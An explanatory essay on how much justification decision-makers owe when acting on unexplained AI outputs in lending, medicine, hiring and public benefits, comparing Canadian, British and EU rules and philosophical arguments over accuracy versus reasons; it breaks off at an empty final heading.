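# How much justification an unexplained AI output needs in government, finance, medicine and business

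## What an unexplained output is and what could justify acting on it

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score loan applicants, flag patients at risk, rank job candidates and inform decisions about benefits or criminal sentences. These systems take data about a case and return a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a piece of text. If nobody can say why the system produced that output rather than another, it is an *unexplained output*. The *decision-maker* is the person or organisation that must act on the output or set it aside, and that answers for the decision. The *affected person* is whoever the decision is about. Law, medicine and lending had customs about how much justification a decision-maker must be able to show long before computers. Machine learning strains those customs because a model can have a good record even though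 its outputs come with none of the reasons a human official would have offered.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a €15,000 loan because a model gave her a score below the bank's cut-off, and she asks why. She may want to know the cause, meaning whatever in her file lowered the score. She may want a good reason for refusing her. Or she may want a way to object, which requires knowing whom to write to and what she can dispute. "Two missed card payments lowered your score" gives the cause. It doesn't explain whether two missed payments should be enough to refuse a loan of this size, and it helps her object only if she knows that she never missed them.

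Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that people whose credit card applications are rejected want reasons that justify the decision, not just an account of what caused it, because they suspect that the bank used the wrong criteria, perhaps ones that work against foreigners. Müller bases this on an analysis of how people hold one another to account, not on a survey, and some applicants surely care only about getting the money next time. But the argument fits the way philosophers have come to define opacity. In 2009 Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to someone who does not know all the elements that matter for knowledge of it. Durán and Formanek revised this definition in 2018, calling a process opaque to someone who cannot access and survey every step of its justification. Under the revised definition, a process could be opaque even to someone who has a full printout of the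 calculation.

The applicant's questions also differ from those of the people who built the system. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) lists typical questions from both. Builders want to know whether the system works as intended and complies with equality law. The affected person wants to know "Am I being treated fairly?" or what to do differently next time. Her first question leads towards *contesting* the decision, which means showing that it was wrong and getting it reversed. With the second, she is seeking *recourse*, which means steps that would bring a better result later, assuming the present one is correct.

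### Why even the builders may have no answer

Most scoring models learn from labelled examples. The developers collect past cases, say 200,000 old loan applications, and attach an answer to each one, called a *label*, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". The model is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training software runs a case through the formula, compares the output with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. After many repetitions the formula reproduces most of the labels, and the developers test it on cases they had held back. Nobody writes a rule about missed payments. The labels need scrutiny because they are often past human decisions. Repayment is an observable event, though a lender sees it only for people who got a loan. In hiring or medicine, the only available label may be a manager's decision to hire someone or a doctor's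 diagnosis. A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce those people's decisions, along with any bias in them.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The builders can still read every number in the resulting formula. Anthropic's researchers wrote in *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* (2023) that they understood exactly the mathematics of a trained network, in which each unit performs simple arithmetic, but did not understand why that arithmetic produced the behaviour they saw.

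Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call this condition inscrutability, meaning that the model's rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot practically inspect them. Their test is whether a person could work through the model's calculations in their head. Four mathematical properties determine how hard that is, and a loan score illustrates each one.

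- **Linearity.** In a linear model every extra €1,000 of income adds the same number of points.
- **Monotonicity.** If the effect of income is monotonic, it always pushes the score in the same direction, even if the size of the push varies.
- **Continuity.** In a continuous model a small change in income never makes the score jump.
- **Dimensionality.** This is the number of variables. People can picture two or three at once and lose track soon after.

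A loan officer can work through a linear scorecard with eight inputs on paper. No one, however well trained, can do this for a model with 600 inputs in which the effect of income rises, falls and jumps depending on thirty other things in the file.

The second obstacle is that a neural network can build intermediate features that match no human concept, so even a reader with unlimited time would lack the words to describe what the calculation is doing. Selbst and Barocas thought this mattered less in credit, where specialists usually choose inputs such as length of employment by hand. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that financial institutions often prefer simple models that their own staff can work with. Many loan refusals therefore come from formulas an expert can read.

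Complexity also doesn't rule out every kind of explanation. In Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), the computer scientist Ed Felten points out that anyone with access to a model can test whether its result would have changed if, for example, a person were a year older or earned $1,000 more. He argues that complexity can make a model hard to understand as a whole but never prevents anyone from getting these particular answers. A commenter on the post fairly replied that if the model is erratic enough, you can't infer the result for an extra $501 from the results for an extra $500 and an extra $1,000.

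Researchers disagree about how deep the difficulty goes. Kroll (2018) argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most single neurons, the small arithmetic units of a neural network, in models of up to trillions of parameters. A neuron in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and the field took it as proof that networks bundle unrelated things together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news account of the debate. Some measurements in Shone and Dunlap's (2026) *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,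 Part 1* support this view. In the cases they sampled from language models, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

In the same news account, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center takes the opposite view, estimating that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, and Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. The two sides differ partly because they are counting different things. A person can know every word in a contract and still not understand the contract. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, so even a single fact is spread widely. Explaining why a particular applicant got a particular score requires the combined path through all the units involved, and readable neurons are only a start. Barez and colleagues,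 writing in November 2026, still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

### When someone knows and will not say

When a bank clerk says that "the system decided", the applicant cannot tell whether the reasons are unknown or the clerk is declining to give them. Under what Müller calls *shallow opacity*, the institution could find out the reasons, and the applicant doesn't know them because the institution, which holds the power, chose to leave her uninformed. Under *standard opacity*, even the experts cannot find out the reasons.

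Firms have reasons to keep their decision rules secret, and some of these reasons are legitimate. Selbst and Barocas mention trade secrets, which lose their legal protection unless the owner guards them, and the worry that applicants will game a rule once they know it. They stress that such secrecy isn't specific to machine learning, since a bank can also keep a paper rulebook secret. They treat expertise as a separate, third obstacle, because most people wouldn't understand a company's source code even if the company published all of it.

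The remedies have little in common. A court or regulator can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, or the bank can end it by changing its policy. If the model is inscrutable, the same order produces a very large file of numbers that doesn't explain the score. The first question is therefore whether anyone at the bank or its supplier could find out why the score was low. Górski notes that several firms often share the work of building and running a system, and that trade secrecy or poor communication can leave each of them ignorant of the others' part. A bank that buys its scores may honestly not know something that its supplier could quickly look up.

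### Explanation and justification

An *explanation* is an account of what led a system to its output, and a *justification* is what makes it right to act on that output. Writers on AI define the distinction in slightly different ways. *Explaining Explanations in AI* reports a version in which an explanation answers how the system arrived at a prediction, and a justification answers why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. That second question is too narrow for a refused loan, because the bank might be correct that the applicant would default and still have relied on something the law forbids it to consider. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a justification must show why the decision is right and just, and it treats the explanation as one part of the justification. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by contrast, a justification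 says why a decision is good and need not describe the process that produced it.

The looser tie matches what courts do, since nobody expects a judge to report the brain activity behind a ruling. Felten remarks that a judge who is asked to explain a ruling gives a justification. The judge may have ruled more harshly because of a sore knee or a spouse who had just crashed the car, but the written opinion will mention neither. Górski makes the same point with two terms from the philosophy of science, the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the grounds they give for it).

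When the reasons given for a decision can differ from its causes, they can be used to hide how it was made. Felten argues that having to give reasons keeps a judge's mind on the factors that are supposed to matter, even when the stated reasons are incomplete. This argument does not carry over easily to a scoring model, because the calculation is finished before anyone starts writing the reasons. Having to give reasons can then improve the decision only if the person who writes them also has the power to change the result.

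An output can have an explanation without a justification, or the reverse. In Górski's example, the explanation for a rejected loan application is that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, and that the applicant would have got the loan at 50 or younger. Even if this is accurate, it justifies nothing and gives her a reason to complain. In Felten's example, a credit model uses the colour of people's socks, and sound studies show that sock colour is associated with default even after allowing for other factors. The model is open and easy to follow, yet many people would find the refusal unreasonable. Selbst and Barocas think such cases expose a weak step in most calls for explanation. People rely on intuition to judge whether the way a model works is acceptable. Intuition copes well with blatant cases like age but is little help with sock colour, and machine learning is useful because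 it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed.

An unexplained output can also be a sound basis for acting, as in the monitoring of premature babies that Müller describes. Analysts fed continuous heart, oxygen and other readings into a data system and found patterns that preceded potentially fatal conditions, before any symptoms appeared. Suppose no doctor can say why one of these patterns precedes an infection, but the hospital has counted how often it does and how often the alarm is false. A nurse then has good reason to check the baby when the alarm sounds. Felten also accepts that people can have confidence in a system they don't understand if they can reliably estimate its error rate with statistics, and says engineers can design it to shut down or switch to a simpler method if errors increase. One of his readers objected that with an airliner or a reactor, you need to know that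 the system has strayed outside its limits before the errors occur. People have long disputed whether a good record can ever be enough on its own.

### What a decision-maker can offer, and to whom

For Müller, the aim is that the humans who use an AI can explain the decisions they based on it. The AI isn't expected to explain its own reasoning, since that would credit it with far more moral autonomy than people now do. The bank could offer four kinds of support for its decision to refuse the loan.

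| Support | What the bank would show | Who leans on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for this case | The facts in her file and the lending rule that they fall under | The applicant, and a court if she sues |
| Track record | How often applicants with scores like hers defaulted, in which groups and years | The loan officer and the regulator |
| Fair procedure | Which data the developers chose and why, what they tested and rejected, who signed it off | The regulator and the court |
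| Route to challenge | A named person who can correct the file and reverse the refusal | The applicant |

Reasons for the case help her most, partly because they commit the bank to a standard. *The Case Against Explainability* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who says that a reason for a particular decision is typically a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. If the bank refuses her because she missed two payments, the next applicant who missed two payments can hold it to the same standard. A list of percentages showing how much each input counted in her case does not commit the bank in this way. Górski therefore expects a justification to set out the facts, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument connecting them. He compares the bank to a court that calls an expert witness. The court may follow the expert nearly every time, but it cannot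 justify its judgment just by saying that an expert has decided.

A track record is more useful to people who see many outputs. If a score is right nine times in ten, a loan officer who handles fifty files a week knows roughly how much to rely on it, but an applicant sees only her own score and can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Some professional users need both the record and the reasons. Deeks (2019) describes an American judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge is the main user of the score, but she must also give reasons for the sentence and consider the possibility of reversal on appeal. The track record helps her decide how much weight to give the score, but she can't cite it as a reason for the sentence in a particular case.

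Evidence of a fair procedure is most useful when a model is inscrutable, or when its rules can be understood but seem strange. Selbst and Barocas suggest that developers can then sometimes justify the model by documenting the care they took, including the options they considered and rejected, none of which is visible in the finished formula. A regulator can inspect these records across a whole portfolio of loans. They are weaker evidence about the refusal of any single loan, because careful developers also build models that make mistakes.

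A route to challenge helps bring mistakes to light, but it does not show that the refusal was right, and it depends on the other kinds of support. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explaining AI aims to let interested parties judge whether a decision is justified, and that an affected person may need an explanation in order to challenge or appeal it. An appeal form is of little use to someone who does not know what to dispute. A refused applicant also needs different information than the bank's engineers do. Górski lists developers, auditors, oversight boards, analysts and clients as separate audiences and doubts that any one explanation could serve them all. If the bank sends the applicant the model weights its developers use to find bugs, she still will not know whether to check her payment history, dispute the rule or apply again later.

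## Setting how much justification a decision needs

When a bank owes a refused applicant more explanation than "the system decided", it should settle how much more before anyone chooses a model or an explanation technique. Otherwise, it may send her whatever its software produces most easily. The bank should start by imagining a wrong output and tracing how it would affect people.

Severity comes first, and it should be judged by the harm to the person hit hardest, because the average loss can be small even when one household is ruined. Reversibility is the share of the loss that a later correction restores. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan today can grant it next month, but a tenant evicted after her benefit stopped doesn't get her flat back when the payments resume. The number of people affected matters because a faulty model repeats its mistake on every file with the same feature, whereas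 a tired loan officer misjudges a single file.

People tend to look harder for errors when they bear the loss. A company that misroutes its own invoices pays for the mistake, so it has good reason to fix it. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant bears most of the loss and the bank loses only its margin. Choice matters for a similar reason, since a shopper can ignore a bad recommendation but a benefit claimant can't take her claim to another welfare office.

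Some errors also take longer to discover than others. A misrouted invoice comes back within days, but a bank may never learn that an applicant it refused a loan would have repaid. Finally, an agency with the public power to stop a payment or detain a person owes reasons even when its decision is right, because it acts under law on everyone's behalf.

### A rough sum, with four cases

Several of these factors fit into a simple formula:

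Uncorrected harm = decisions × error rate × loss per error × (1 − chance an error is caught)

The formula and figures below are the author's own illustration, not measurements of real systems. Each row covers one year. The row for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, counts only missed cases.

| Use | Decisions | Error rate | Loss per error | Chance caught | Uncorrected harm | Harm per decision |
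|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice routing | 200,000 | 3% | €40 | 95% | €12,000 | €0.06 |
| Loan refusal | 10,000 | 10% | €1,500 | 5% | €1,425,000 | €142.50 |
| Sepsis alert | 20,000 | 0.5% | €50,000 | 80% | €1,000,000 | €50 |
| Benefit stoppage | 2,000 | 10% | €6,000 | 30% | €840,000 | €420 |

In the loan row, 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong. Each wrong refusal costs the applicant €1,500, perhaps through more expensive credit elsewhere. Applicants get one in twenty of these refusals reversed, or 50, and the remaining 950 cost them a total of €1,425,000.

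In this calculation, an explanation has value only if it helps catch or prevent errors. Suppose a letter with proper reasons raises the chance of catching a wrong refusal from 5% to 25%. The harm falls by €300,000, or €30 per refusal, so the letters are worth writing if they cost less than €30 each. The bank pays for the letters and the applicants get the savings, which is one reason lenders may not write them unprompted. Prevention can be worth about as much. If the developers study the explanations, find a data fault and cut the error rate from 10% to 8%, the harm falls by €285,000, and people who would never have complained benefit too.

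For the invoice tool, even a perfect explanation could save at most six cents an invoice. An explanation attached to a sepsis alert can't help the patients the alert misses, and they account for all the harm in the sepsis row. It might help a nurse dismiss a false alarm faster, but a hospital would do better to spend its money on testing how many cases the alert misses and having nurses continue to check patients who haven't triggered it.

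The formula also treats a caught error as harmless, which is false for benefits. If a successful appeal restores only half the loss, the uncorrected harm rises from €840,000 to €1,020,000. A better letter that doubles the chance of catching a wrong stoppage, from 30% to 60%, then saves €180,000 instead of €360,000. The timing of the reasons can matter as much as their content, because sending the same letter a month before the payment stops would recover much of the difference.

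These calculations are useful mainly for putting decisions in rough order. The bank has to guess its error rate among refused applicants, and if the true rate is 2%, the harm is a fifth of the figure in the table. Loans also rank above benefits in total harm, although a claimant whose benefits are wrongly stopped loses four times as much as a wrongly refused loan applicant and probably had less to begin with.

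Some considerations don't belong in the sum. A lender that refuses people because of their religion may still have a low error rate. A claimant whose payment stops without explanation suffers an indignity even if the agency was right to stop it. And an agency that never gives reasons loses its claim to be applying the law, however accurate its decisions are. A high total is a good reason to demand more justification, but where someone's rights are at stake, an agency or a bank must give reasons even when the total is low.

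### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to grade a system's impact before they use it. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It builds on an older legal principle that the more a decision matters to a person, the more procedural fairness the law requires. The grades range from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact and usually brief, reversible effects, to Level IV, for decisions with very high impact and often irreversible, perpetual effects.

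The 2023 version of the directive has four levels, but the duty to explain increases only once, at Level II. A department with a Level I system must publish a general explanation of the system's common results. From Level II upwards, it must also give an explanation to each person it denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action against. Other duties continue to increase with the level. Outside experts must review the system from Level II upwards, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

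A November 2024 proposal in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* kept the two steps but asked for fuller refusal letters. The letters would describe the principal factors behind the output, such as the weights of certain inputs, and how officers had used it. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger senior accountability and better testing among its aims. A department drafting refusal letters now should take the exact wording from the amended directive.

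A department finds a system's level by answering 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation in the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers can add up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of that maximum puts the system in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

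That deduction can change the grade. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II, where the 2023 rules allow it to decide without direct human involvement. Some discount is reasonable because good safeguards make errors rarer or easier to catch, but they don't reduce the loss to a person whose case still goes wrong.

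Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should select the lowest-scoring option. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it means that not knowing counts as low risk. The risk questions cover, among other things, the algorithm's ability to explain its outputs, which a department with an unexplained output may not know. A careful department would select the highest-scoring option when it can't answer a risk question.

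### The British alternative to levels

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), offers guidance on choosing the kind of explanation a person needs, separate from the statutory rules on automated decisions. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types:

- the rationale, or reasons for the outcome
- responsibility, including whom to contact for a human review
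- the data used
- fairness
- safety and performance
- the system's impact on the person and on society

The ICO uses the word "explanation" broadly. A safety and performance explanation is largely the system's track record, and a responsibility explanation gives the person affected a way to challenge the decision. Each type of explanation can describe either the process behind the system or the outcome in one case.

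Organisations start with rationale and responsibility explanations, then add other types to suit the case. ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five factors: the domain, the impact on the individual, the data, the urgency and the audience. The data factor depends partly on whether the person can change what the data describes. Someone refused a loan because of her spending can spend differently, so the reasons are useful to her. A patient can't change the genetic data behind a diagnosis and may care more about whether the system is reliable. For urgent decisions, the ICO would put explanations of consequences and safety first. This suits the sepsis alert, because bedside staff don't have time to study a list of contributing factors.

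The worked examples in the ICO's *Task 1* follow the same reasoning. A rejected job applicant needs a fairness explanation because past discrimination may have shaped the training data. For a system that helps a radiologist find cancer, safety and performance come first. A tool that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer needs much less justification than one that sorts patients in critical care. But the ICO offers no cut-offs and says there is no hard and fast rule, so two careful organisations could treat the same case differently and both claim to have followed the guidance.

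### The EU's list and its start dates

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by how they are used. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, selecting job applicants, deciding eligibility for public benefits and triaging emergency patients. A separate rule classifies AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, as high-risk.

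Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025), a law firm's commentary, quotes the standard as "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It says the right complements the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already implies such a right. On a narrow reading, a bank could comply by telling an applicant that her score counted heavily and fell below the cut-off, without saying why it was low. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, says the information must let people challenge decisions effectively, which the bank's explanation would not do.

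In October 2025, Clyde & Co gave 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. The EU then revised the timetable for high-risk systems during 2026. Article 27, which requires certain organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a listed system, now applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. That later date may not apply to Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act. For a lender, preparing early to answer requests under Article 86 is a small burden compared with the consequences of refusing one unlawfully.

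On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for the Article 27 assessments, open for comment until 15 January 2027. Once the Commission adopts the final version, organisations covered by Article 27 must use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

### Rating each right separately

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a May 2026 note from the Commission's research department, gives a more detailed method for researchers applying for EU funding. It isn't official EU guidance, though Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, assessors rate each affected right from low to very high. They weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the difficulty of putting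 things right. They don't use numbers or average across rights. In October 2026, the Catalan data protection authority released a free program that also rates four risk indicators for each right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

The ban on averaging matters most when a system badly threatens one right but not the others. Under Mantelero's method, a very high rating for the right to health stands, however harmless the system is to privacy. Canada's method adds up points across areas, and the questions about the decision and its impact carry only 60 of the 169 points. Although real systems rarely have such lopsided answers, a system could score the maximum on those questions and zero on the rest, which would give it 36% and place it in Level II.

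Without numbers, one assessor's "medium" may be another's "high", and nobody can check the reasoning as they could check a calculation. Mantelero concedes in a note that ethics reviewers may assess very similar projects differently.

### Where the grades part company

The table places the four earlier cases on each scale. The placements are the author's judgements, and the Canadian column shows where each case would fall if a federal body ran the system.

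| Case | Canada | ICO | AI Act | Mantelero's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice routing | Probably outside the directive | Little to explain | Not listed | Low for every right |
| Loan refusal | Level II, or III for large loans | Rationale, responsibility, fairness | Listed | High for equal treatment if bias is plausible |
| Sepsis alert | Level III or IV | Safety and performance | High-risk as a medical device, or listed if it triages emergency patients | Very high for health |
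| Benefit stoppage | Level III | Rationale, responsibility, fairness | Listed | High for social assistance |

Every scale sets a high requirement for stopping benefits and a low one for the invoice tool, but the scales differ on the sepsis alert. Canada's rules would require expert review, senior approval and a human decision, but they wouldn't require anyone to write to the patient, because that duty arises only from a refusal or a regulatory action. In the EU, Article 86 would cover the alert if it counted as emergency triage but not if it were high-risk only as a medical device, even though the danger to the patient is the same in both cases. The ICO seems to have the most sensible approach here, because it asks the hospital for evidence that the alert works.

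The AI Act's list has one entry for credit, which covers both a €500 overdraft and a €300,000 mortgage. A scale based on impact would rate them differently.

Lists that grade AI by sector catch trivial uses in serious fields, and organisations then spend effort explaining outputs that hardly matter. For example, the Government of Canada describes a machine-learning model that sorts employment insurance cases so that officers can deal with the important ones first. A wrong decision about employment insurance can leave someone without income, but the model only sets the order of the work. If a department judged the effects of such a model to be slight and brief, Canada's scale could put it in Level I, where a general published explanation is enough.

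Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. A similar sorting model used by a European agency might therefore be high-risk if it evaluated the claimants themselves, even though it could fall in Canada's lowest level.

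Whether the sorting is harmless depends on how long the cases at the bottom of the pile wait. If officers reach them a day later, a Level I grade would be fair. If they wait three months, the model's ranking in effect determines who goes without money. Similarly, advertising is usually low-stakes, but the ICO points out that a system showing leadership jobs mainly to men raises an obvious question of fairness.

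Lists are still harder to manipulate than self-assessments. A bank can't avoid Annex III by estimating a low error rate, while a department that fills in its own questionnaire has some interest in a low score. A list therefore works best as a minimum. An organisation should first meet the duties the list imposes, then grade the particular use by what a wrong output would do, and require more justification where the list has missed something. Grading the sorting model this way means finding out how long the last claimant in the queue has waited.

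## Deciding whether a good track record is enough

A hospital that grades its sepsis alert as high-stakes still has to decide what kind of justification to offer. Some philosophers think a good track record is enough, even if the alert's output comes with no explanation. Others think institutions owe people reasons however good the record is.

### The case for accuracy

The case for relying on the record alone rests on four claims:

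- People may use a method that works before anyone knows why it works.
- Evidence from outside a model can show that it works.
- Outcomes reveal discrimination without a look inside the model.
- Human decision-makers are opaque too.

If all four are true, a hospital that picks a less accurate system because it comes with explanations accepts more wrong decisions and gets little in return.

Doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before learning how it relieves pain, and they still can't say exactly how lithium steadies mood. Theories have also misled them. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London applied this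 history to AI. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), he concluded that putting explainability ahead of accuracy is unwarranted where the underlying causes are poorly known, because patients would suffer missed diagnoses and needless tests. The argument is weaker in lending or benefits, where people wrote the rules and ought to know their purpose.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the theory that a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the process behind it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow that process. To show that an imagined system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, its developers would check its calculations against known solutions and its results against experimental data. They would test whether the results are artefacts of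 the way they built the model. They would also review the history of successful and failed implementations and ask experts for their judgement.

Experts can reject a model even if it tests well. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) discusses a system designed to infer criminality from faces. Buijsman points out that such a system might pass a technical accuracy test but would fail the reliabilist standard, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. Durán (2025) adds that reliability depends on how people use and maintain an algorithm, so a hospital can't rely forever on the test results it saw when it bought the system.

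Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable output is enough to decide what to do. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once for safety, while another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both believe the output, so a record of its accuracy can't settle their disagreement.

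Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that discrimination can be found without examining how a model works. As Buijsman summarises the argument, developers can identify bias from the distribution of outcomes and correct it with techniques that don't require an explanation. Suppose a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men whose finances look the same. The lender has reason to investigate even if it doesn't know how the model works. But the comparison doesn't help a woman whom the lender refused because a stranger's debt appeared on her file. That error isn't tied to any group, so it may never show up in the totals.

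### The double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to a standard that people have never met. A loan officer may decide largely on how much they like the applicant in the first few seconds. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should rise with the stakes and be the same for people and machines. They support a right to an explanation that resembles the reasons people give one another, such as which factors counted most, and they see little use in tracing a model's internal workings.

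Ordinary intuitions may be biased against machines. In three experiments, Bonezzi (2022) found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers attribute this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the argument that it is a mistake to demand more transparency from opaque AI because it is already at least as transparent as people. The conclusion doesn't follow if people are also too opaque. A welfare office could treat both alike by demanding better reasons from its officers as well as its AI. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

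Unlike a score, a loan officer's stated reason commits the bank to a standard, even if it poorly describes how the officer decided.

### The case for reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its outputs when deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that they had a right to know.

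Vredenburgh adopts an account of rights on which a right restricts what decision-makers may do, and people can claim one only if three conditions hold. The restriction must protect an important, widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept. The interest here is *informed self-advocacy*, which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. For example, a teacher who doesn't know what raises her score from the model can't adjust her teaching next year or show that the score was wrong.

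Vredenburgh applies the right only to institutions that have authority over people and that people can't realistically avoid, including some private ones. An office that used only paper files would owe the same explanations. It would have to tell people what produced a decision under its rules and what reasons support it, and experts would help them for free.

Seth Lazar argues that power brings a duty to explain. *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a summary from his research group, MINT, presents his central claim that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. Buijsman reads Lazar as holding that even a system that produced the best possible outcomes would lack democratic legitimacy if the people under it had no way to counteract its power.

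*No right to an explanation* replies directly to this line of thought, arguing that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. The case for a right is weaker where there is no authority to resist, as when a patient has an infection. It is strongest for someone like the dismissed teacher, who has lost something to an institution that could have decided otherwise.

### Accurate systems and the people who use them

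Buijsman's main argument is meant to persuade people who care only about results. Accuracy is a property of the AI system, but outcomes depend on the system together with the people who use it. For a yes-or-no decision that a person makes after seeing the output, the relation is:

Share of right decisions = (system right × person follows it) + (system wrong × person corrects it)

A system that is right 90% of the time can still make a person's decisions worse. If she follows 80% of its right outputs and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, she decides 72% + 3% = 75% of cases correctly, which is worse than if she would have got 78% right on her own. (The figures for the person are invented.) It is also hard to improve on the system's accuracy by checking its outputs. A reviewer who overrides one in twenty of the right outputs has to correct 45% of the wrong ones just to match the system running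 alone.

Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored accurate advice or followed bad advice, and argues that good explanations would help them tell good advice from bad. He admits that the evidence for this is limited, since the usual explanation techniques have made little difference.

His other argument is that explanations are useful when people discover mistakes later. An explanation can help applicants contest a decision, and it can show engineers what went wrong so that they can prevent a repeat. Engineers can sometimes guess the cause without one, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which has a similar shape and colour. Most errors are subtler, and if nobody can fix them, the system may seem less reliable as people discover more of them.

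Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results after all this, an argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. A hospital therefore has to compare decisions made with and without the system, in the conditions where staff will use it. The comparison with aspirin supports this, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while a test on stored records counts correct outputs, which is closer to a laboratory result. London also wanted trials that measure the effect on patients.

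### When there is no correct answer to check against

An AI system can have a record of accuracy only if somebody eventually learns the right answer. A company can find out that an invoice went to the wrong department, and a hospital can see whether a patient develops sepsis, although doctors may disagree about borderline cases. In hiring, the answers used to score the system are often managers' past decisions, and in those cases the record measures agreement with managers rather than accuracy.

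A model can agree closely with past decisions and still often be wrong. Suppose a model agrees with 95% of a company's past hiring decisions, and the managers who made them were right 80% of the time. The model could be right anywhere from 75% to 85% of the time. The company can't tell where in that range the model falls, and in practice it doesn't know how often the managers were right either.

A model's outputs can also affect the evidence used to judge it. An agency that investigates only the benefit claims its model flags will find fraud only among those claims, so the model will look better than it is.

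Reliabilists can reply that experts will catch faults that a track record misses, as they did with the system that judged criminality from faces. That fault was easy to spot from the input alone. In a hiring model with 600 ordinary inputs, none is so obviously objectionable, and experts would need some account of how the model uses them. Durán and Jongsma can accept this, since they count transparency among the things that contribute to a model's reliability. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, sees a similar difficulty in medicine, where opacity matters partly because it can undermine efforts to make sure a model works for patients other than those it was trained on.

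### When the available explanation is false

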